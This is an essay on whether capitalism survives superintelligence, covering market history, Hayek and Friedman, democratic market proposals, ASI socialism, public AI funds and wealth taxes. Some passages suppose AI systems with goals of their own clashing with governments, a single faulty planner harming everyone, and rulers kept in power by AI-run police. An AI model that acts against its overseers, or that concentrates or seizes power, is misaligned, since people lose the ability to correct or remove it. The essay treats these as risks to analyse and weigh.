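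Figures for long-run share returns can leave out such losses. Researchers often start with the markets that exist today and trace them backwards, which excludes markets that closed. To reduce this survivorship bias, the economists Philippe Jorion and William Goetzmann collected share prices from 39 countries for a 1999 paper. Between 1921 and 1996, American shares rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, not counting dividends, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%. Over 75 years, £100 would have grown to about £2,350 at the American rate and about £180 at the median rate.

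Even an average that includes the closed markets can understate the danger. Suppose there are ten stock markets of equal size. Eight grow by 5% a year for fifty years, and governments confiscate everything in the other two. The average return across all ten is still about 4.5% a year, although a fifth of the investors have lost everything.

Famous examples of compound interest also leave out the losers. Keynes calculated that every £1 the English sailor Francis Drake brought home in 1580 had become £100,000 by 1930. His calculation follows one of the most successful investment histories in the world. Drake had also stolen the money from Spain, so its previous owners earned nothing from it.

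### What stayed the same

In every past case, production depended on human labour and knowledge and the consent of many people, which helps explain why capitalism adapted. Workers could strike for higher wages because the machines could not run without operators. Governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. Owners could not run a railway without engineers and managers who understood things they did not.

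Superintelligence could remove all three needs. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) writes in *Elon’s Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong* that no previous innovation, "from fire to the internet", could have replaced humans altogether. When steam engines replaced muscle power and computers replaced clerks, people could move to work that the machines could not do. If machines could do all work, the new jobs people found after 1800 or 1950 would be poor evidence that they would find new ones again.

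Some of these failed forecasts are therefore more reassuring than others. Marx was wrong partly because workers' labour was valuable and their anger was dangerous, which may no longer be true when machines do the work and guard the factories. Schumpeter was wrong partly because founders with unusual ideas kept appearing, which would matter less if AI had better ideas than they did. But Keynes was wrong partly because people kept wanting more, often to keep up with each other. Superintelligence would not necessarily change that, and people may go on competing for scarce things to outdo their neighbours. Mason's 2015 forecast failed largely because companies could use the law to keep control of information that was cheap to copy. They could do the same with AI as long as courts and governments protected their claims.

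Stronger groups in history have sometimes needed neither the labour nor the consent of weaker ones. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, considers the devastation of indigenous cultures by colonialism the closest precedent for what AI might do. Settlers in Australia and much of North America mainly wanted land, and they took it from the people who lived there. In India, British rulers depended on local farmers, soldiers and taxpayers, whom they exploited severely but did not try to replace. Disease and differences in population also explain much of this contrast, but it suggests that being useful to the powerful gives people some protection, even under a very unjust government. Carvalho expects extreme inequality from AI unless governments act, and considers competition policy a critical tool.

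Consent is the hardest of the three to judge. Voters who had lost their wages would presumably demand a share of the wealth from AI. A 2025 paper on gradual human disempowerment argues that a state living on taxes from AI would have little reason to listen to those voters, much as some oil states can ignore their citizens. Goldstein and Salib object that this comparison fits only countries that live on income from abroad and need few people to collect it. If citizens owned the AIs, the government would depend on their taxes, and they could threaten to shut down production. If one company owned all the AIs, voters could elect a government that would take its profits and share them out. Norway has also remained democratic despite its great oil wealth.

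This is a good argument about a country that is still a working democracy when AI takes over production, just as Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found oil. But owners can threaten a government with a strike only if they can switch the machines off, and an election matters only if the people who control the machines accept the result. A government whose AI systems ran the factories, collected the taxes and staffed the police would have little to fear from a strike or an election.

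Goldstein and Salib also doubt that the risk of revolution would disappear. New technology might give ordinary people more powerful weapons, which would make governments more cautious but could also lead them to watch everybody much more closely. AI agents with goals of their own might also come into conflict with a country's leaders and press for redistribution, but this might produce a welfare state for AIs that did little for humans.

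The relevance of capitalism's history depends on how much the economy still needs people. As long as AI systems rely on human builders, engineers and customers who earn wages, that history is a good reason to expect capitalism to adapt again. It is a much weaker guide to an economy in which machines can do everything, and it includes no case of a singleton that could run production without anyone's help. This lack of precedent also weakens predictions that capitalism will end, because institutions can survive after losing their original purpose. Britain still has a monarchy centuries after its kings stopped running the government, and a superintelligence or its owners might likewise keep private property and markets after production no longer required them.

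## If markets were no longer needed, should people keep them?

If a superintelligence could run an economy at least as well as markets do, efficiency would no longer be a reason to keep private property and prices, but people might still want them. Markets spread power among many owners, let people act on values their neighbours reject, and let workers change employers and customers change sellers. They also expose mistakes, because a firm that serves people badly loses money to one that serves them better. Economists made most of these arguments against human planners, and some are weaker against a planner that is cleverer and better-intentioned than any ministry.

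### Power, exit and dissent

Many socialists hoped to abolish the power of private owners by transferring it to society. Hayek (1945), in *The Road to Serfdom*, replied that concentrating this power would make it much greater. For example, a woman whom one of a town's hundred employers dislikes can apply to the other ninety-nine, but if a single body owns all hundred workplaces and refuses her, she has nowhere else in town to apply.

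For the same reason, Hayek thought that letting people spend their income freely would help little if a planner controlled production. Equal tokens would let Ada choose between the apples and oil on offer, but she couldn't buy a newspaper that the planner had decided not to print.

Hayek also doubted that a planner could be impartial. Unlike a rule of the road, which applies to everyone, a decision about how many pigs to raise or buses to run favours some people over others, so somebody has to judge whose needs matter more. He compared people who agree to have a plan without agreeing on its goals to travellers who commit to a journey before choosing a destination. He accepted some kinds of welfare state, though, and thought a rich society could guarantee everyone a minimum of food, shelter and clothing.

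Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* that political freedom requires private enterprise but that private enterprise does not guarantee it, since Fascist Italy and Spain had private enterprise without political freedom. He thought economic power was easier to spread than political power because one person can become a millionaire without another ceasing to be one, whereas a country can have only one president.

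He asked how a socialist country could let people campaign for capitalism, even if its leaders sincerely wanted to. The campaigners would have to get their salaries, paper, printing and meeting hall from the government. In a capitalist country, a radical has to persuade only one rich backer. Friedrich Engels, a wealthy businessman, supported Karl Marx.

This protection depends on the number of potential backers. Suppose each has a 1% chance of agreeing to pay for a campaign, independently of the others. With a thousand potential backers, the campaigner will almost certainly find one. With ten, the chance is about 10%. Friedman's argument therefore supports widely spread wealth more than capitalism as such. If the owners of a few AI companies held most of the world's capital, private property would do much less to protect dissent.

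Friedman's main example also supports both sides. From 1947 Hollywood studios refused to hire suspected communists, but the blacklisted writer Dalton Trumbo won an Oscar under a false name. The producer later said he had a duty to his shareholders to buy the best script. Friedman concluded that the profit motive had defeated the blacklist. But private firms had imposed it, and it lasted more than a decade.

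An aligned superintelligence could answer several of these objections. It could give everyone an equal income, whatever their opinions, and print anything that anyone paid for. But people would have these freedoms only as long as the planner kept providing them. If it stopped printing, people could not turn to another printer, because nobody else would own a press.

Markets also make it easier to live in ways that other people dislike. Suppose raising its children without AI is worth 50 units of welfare to a family, but 99 neighbours disapprove and lose one unit each. A planner that maximised total welfare would forbid it. In a market, the family could buy land and raise its children there as it liked. A planner could ignore such disapproval as a rule, but it would need to know when disapproval is justified. For example, most people would want somebody to stop the family from running software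 that could suffer, and a market alone would not do so.

### Markets governed by voters

In their August 2026 paper, Goldstein and Salib argue that democratically governed market economies are the best way to manage even the far future, including space colonies and societies with many kinds of minds. They recommend choosing good institutions instead of trying to specify the best outcome. They accept that a superintelligent planner might beat markets if it were cheaper to run, but say that policymakers can't assume there will be a "perfect AI overlord".

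They concede that one standard argument for democracy may get weaker. The argument is that if each voter is more likely than not to be right, a majority of a large electorate is very likely to be right. But majority voting will add little accuracy once AI makes accurate predictions for everyone. They put more weight on what elections make leaders do.

A leader with £1 billion to spend can hand it to supporters or use it to clean up the air, and cleaner air is worth £1,000 to every citizen. A dictator who needs the support of 100 generals can give each of them £10 million, so they will prefer the cash. An elected leader who needs five million votes can offer only £200 each, so clean air wins more support. This is the core of selectorate theory, and Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason for it to fail in the far future. It might fail if machines replace the generals without enlarging the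 group whose support a leader needs, since a ruler with obedient robot police might need nobody's support.

The right to vote also makes promises of redistribution believable, because poor people can still enforce those promises after the threat of revolution has passed. Ordinary people would remain the economy's main customers if taxes on AI gave them enough to spend, so firms would still have a reason to make what people wanted.

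Elections correct errors even when voters know little about policy. Voters need only notice that things are going badly, and they can then remove the government without bloodshed. Losing parties usually accept the result because they may win next time. Democracies can also change their own voting rules and constitutions. Goldstein and Salib think the ability to correct errors will become more valuable, since the future is more uncertain than ever and a dictator who never aged could keep a bad policy going for centuries.

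The paper's remaining argument for liberalism concerns disagreement about what is good. Elections and parliaments let groups that disagree reach compromises, and rights protect the groups that lose. Societies that include enhanced humans, uploads and AIs may have far more to disagree about. Public argument may also improve people's values over time, though the paper's case does not depend on this.

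Some researchers fear that AI will instead lock in one set of values forever. Goldstein and Salib reply that the best-known version of this argument assumes a single institution with unchallenged military and economic dominance, and no such institution has ever existed. Elections, rights and the separation of powers are meant to prevent one. They also doubt that rival groups would agree to have AIs enforce a permanent bargain when those groups could use contracts and laws that can be changed later.

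This is a good reply to the idea that a democracy would vote for permanent rule by a machine. It is weaker if one company or government gets so far ahead that it doesn't need anyone else's agreement. The lack of a precedent is also weak evidence, because nobody has ever had a superintelligence. The paper also replies that locked-in values might do little harm, since markets can satisfy selfish people's preferences quite well. But it concedes that lock-in would be more worrying if a good life depends on something other than satisfying preferences.

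Goldstein and Salib expect that today's institutions would have to change. AIs with their own goals would need legal rights and duties, so that they had something to lose by breaking the law. Voting would need bigger changes because AIs are cheap to copy. If each copy could vote and cost £10 to create and run until election day, anyone with a little over £500 million could outvote a country's 50 million human voters.

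Goldstein and Salib suggest denying votes to AIs that only do their owners' bidding, since those owners already vote. For other AIs, the law could cap their total share of votes, limit copying, or require copies to have randomly varied political views. It could also require these AIs to hold basic liberal values. Many of these rules would belong in the constitution, so that a temporary majority could not repeal them. Requiring liberal values is hard to reconcile with the paper's support for open disagreement, because deciding what values most future citizens will have is a mild form of lock-in.

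### An AI bound to equal shares

Charlie Guthmann's *In Defense of ASI Socialism*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026, proposes nearly the opposite. Just before artificial superintelligence (ASI) arrives, the state would take long-term control of all capital away from individuals. It would then hand control to an ASI whose constitution required equal distribution. The ASI could use markets among its own parts if they helped, but people would not need to participate. Guthmann would prefer to stop AI progress before then, and agrees that the plan is half-baked.

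He wants the state to act early because the first ASI may do whatever its owners tell it to. If a few people own it, they can use it for their own goals, and redistribution may then become impossible. If the ASI has aims of its own, early action might do no good, but it would still help if the ASI chose to cooperate with people.

Guthmann argues that the usual objection to a planned economy, that it is inefficient, would no longer matter. Even if the planned economy were only 1% as efficient as capitalism with ASI, it would produce more than enough for everyone to live well. For example, if capitalism would make the world a million times richer, the planned economy would still make it ten thousand times richer.

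That is a good argument that people would have enough, but it does not show that most would be better off. Suppose that under capitalism, 10,000 people controlled 90% of everything and the other eight billion shared the rest equally. Each of the eight billion would have about 10% of the world average. If the plan were only 1% as efficient as capitalism, an equal share would be 1% of that average, a tenth of what they would have had under capitalism. They might still prefer the plan, because it would give them an equal claim on things nobody can make more of, such as homes in central New York, and because the 10,000 owners would not control politics.

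The same argument makes it easier to tolerate wasteful markets. If a hundredth of what is possible would be plenty, a planner's greater efficiency is a weak reason to give it control of the economy.

The post compares people under this system to gorillas in a zoo. Keepers feed the gorillas and otherwise mostly leave them alone. A capitalist society pays for the food, but nobody calls the gorillas capitalists or thinks the strongest one should get more bananas. Guthmann likewise sees no reason for an ASI to reward people for their past success. But gorillas can't leave the zoo or dismiss the keepers, and his critics worry that people would be similarly powerless.

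One of them, Ryan-Baylon, wrote that the proposal was unlike any socialism that people have defended and sounded like "enlightened despotism by an incontestable ruler". He also objected to assuming that an ASI will have enough information to solve any problem. More information may not settle disagreements about what distribution is fair. Guthmann accepted that he had used "socialism" loosely, but replied that doing nothing could be just as authoritarian, since the owners of capital might leave him unable to afford a place on Earth, however many goods he had.

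### Taxes, public funds and shares for everyone

Several proposals would keep markets but change who owns what or who gets the income. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks them by how much control they give citizens over capital. A basic income gives people cash, and they can influence companies only through the laws they vote for. With a public fund, the state owns shares and can also vote as a shareholder. With universal basic capital, each citizen owns shares directly and would still receive dividends if a company moved abroad.

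At the far end of the scale, each citizen would own some machines and have a switch to turn them off. People could then stop production, much as workers do when they strike. Trammell and Ho admit that this sounds cartoonish and that a badly designed switch could be very dangerous.

They do not think people would necessarily need such power. Rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour earns little, and this support would not necessarily end if everyone else stopped earning too. The state could also pay people cash and let them buy shares if they wanted more security. But people might save too little, and concentrated ownership could harm even those who had saved enough. A public fund might also manage investments more cheaply than millions of individuals.

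A wealth tax requires the fewest new institutions, but it can be hard to pass. In November 2026, California voters rejected a one-time 5% tax on billionaires by 52.8% to 47.2%. The healthcare union that proposed the tax expected it to raise $100 billion. Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one, according to *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). If the union's estimate was right, spending $378 million was worthwhile for billionaires as a group even if it cut the tax's chance of passing by only 0.4 percentage points.

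Money may not have decided the result. California's Democratic governor and its largest teachers' union also opposed the tax, arguing that a one-time payment would not fix the state's finances. And most working-age Californians can still earn a wage, so the vote is only weak evidence of what people would do if AI took their jobs.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger public fund. *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from his Senate office, describes a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the biggest AI companies, paid in shares, and give the government as many board seats as the other owners. He values the fund at about $7 trillion. A 5% annual dividend would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for every American, according to Newsday. The board seats could matter more than the votes. Under Anthropic's October filing, for instance, the co-founders'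 company will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so the government could not outvote it even with half the ordinary shares.

A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund. This would give one group of political appointees great influence over every leading AI company, combining the two kinds of power that Friedman wanted to keep apart. The bill may also fail in court. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that Congress's research service warned that companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional.

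A more radical option is to divide capital equally once and then let people trade. The second welfare theorem suggests that a large enough transfer could make a market outcome as fair as anyone wanted. Most of the fairness would come from the transfer, so this argument supports redistribution at least as much as markets. In a comment on Guthmann's post, David Mathers described a similar idea as making everyone a capitalist once AIs can be the workers. He added that this draws attention to the AIs' wellbeing.

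An equal start would not last by itself. Some people would save more or invest better, and children born later would have no share unless someone gave them one. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until that year, raises the same problem. Another commenter on the forum post, Denkenberger, describes its idea of giving everyone an equal, sellable slice of the reachable universe. Each slice would be worth very roughly a star and a galaxy, plus an Earth-sized part of a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. People who cared most about the distant future could buy most of the galaxies.

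*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that permanent property rights in space would preserve the inequality that existed before AI. Giving everyone an equal slice of space wouldn't solve this problem, because people who were already richer could buy more of other people's slices. A ban on sales would prevent that, but it would also stop someone from trading a galaxy she will never visit for a better house. A commenter on *AI 2040* doubts that most people could sell their slices, since so many would come onto the market at once.

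### Errors, reversals and the handover

The table compares four of these options by what happens if an AI's aims are slightly wrong, who could reverse the choice, and who would hold power while it took effect.

| Option | If an AI's aims are slightly wrong | Who could reverse the choice | Who holds power during the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private markets, with taxes set by voters | Customers can switch to a better system, if there is one | Voters, at a later election | Present owners and the elected government |
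| Public fund holding AI shares | Officials can vote against a company's plans, if they notice the fault | The legislature, by selling the shares | The fund's managers and whoever appoints them |
| Equal shares of capital, then markets | Customers can switch, and more owners can object | A later government, but only by taking people's property | Whoever values the assets and lists the owners |
| State ownership, then an AI planner | The error reaches everyone at once | Nobody, unless someone keeps an off switch | The state, then the AI |

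Having many AIs is safer than having one only if the rest can contain any that are faulty. Suppose each AI has a 5% chance of a serious fault. A single planner then has a 5% chance of harming everyone. With twenty independent AIs, each serving a twentieth of the population, they will almost certainly not all be faulty, and people can switch away from a bad one. But there is a 64% chance that at least one is faulty, so if one faulty AI could destroy the rest, the single planner would be much safer. AIs from the same few companies might also share a fault, and then switching would not help.

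Markets are most useful against errors that people can see. If an AI builds ugly houses, its customers will notice and go elsewhere. Markets may not correct an AI that slowly changes what its customers find beautiful, because those customers may never want to leave.

Goldstein and Salib imagine a small, well-meaning group that could seize power, with a 20% chance of achieving half of the best possible future. Keeping markets and democracy would certainly achieve 45% of that future. If failure is worth nothing, the takeover achieves only 10% on average, and it would be the better choice only if its chance of success exceeded 90%. But these figures are invented, and if markets and democracy would achieve only 5%, the takeover would be the better choice. The same calculation applies to handing control to an AI planner, so the decision depends on how badly people think ordinary politics will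 go, as well as on how much they trust the planner.

A planner with a fixed term could be easier to reverse. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. But the time limit would help only if the planner respected it or somebody could enforce it. If one official alone could shut the planner down, that official would have great power over everybody else. A democracy could also use a superintelligence as an adviser that proposes plans and argues for them in public. Goldstein and Salib call this the liberal way to use such a machine, though they suspect that people might often reject its advice.

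Elected governments can also make their choices harder to reverse. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that California's voters passed a measure that makes future wealth taxes much harder to enact. The union behind the defeated billionaire tax still plans to try again in 2028.

The handover is the weakest part of Guthmann's plan. For a time, the state would own everything, with no ASI to share it out. The state's leaders could delay the transfer or write the constitution in their own favour, and few people outside the government would have the resources to oppose them. Hayek's warning applies fully at this stage, even if the ASI would be perfectly fair. Not intervening has a similar risk, because a few company founders could be in control when the first superintelligence arrives.

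A gradual transfer would be safer. If the state took 5% of each AI company's original shares every year, it would need ten years to acquire half, and voters could stop the transfer at several elections. But if superintelligence arrived after two years, the public would own only a tenth of those shares.
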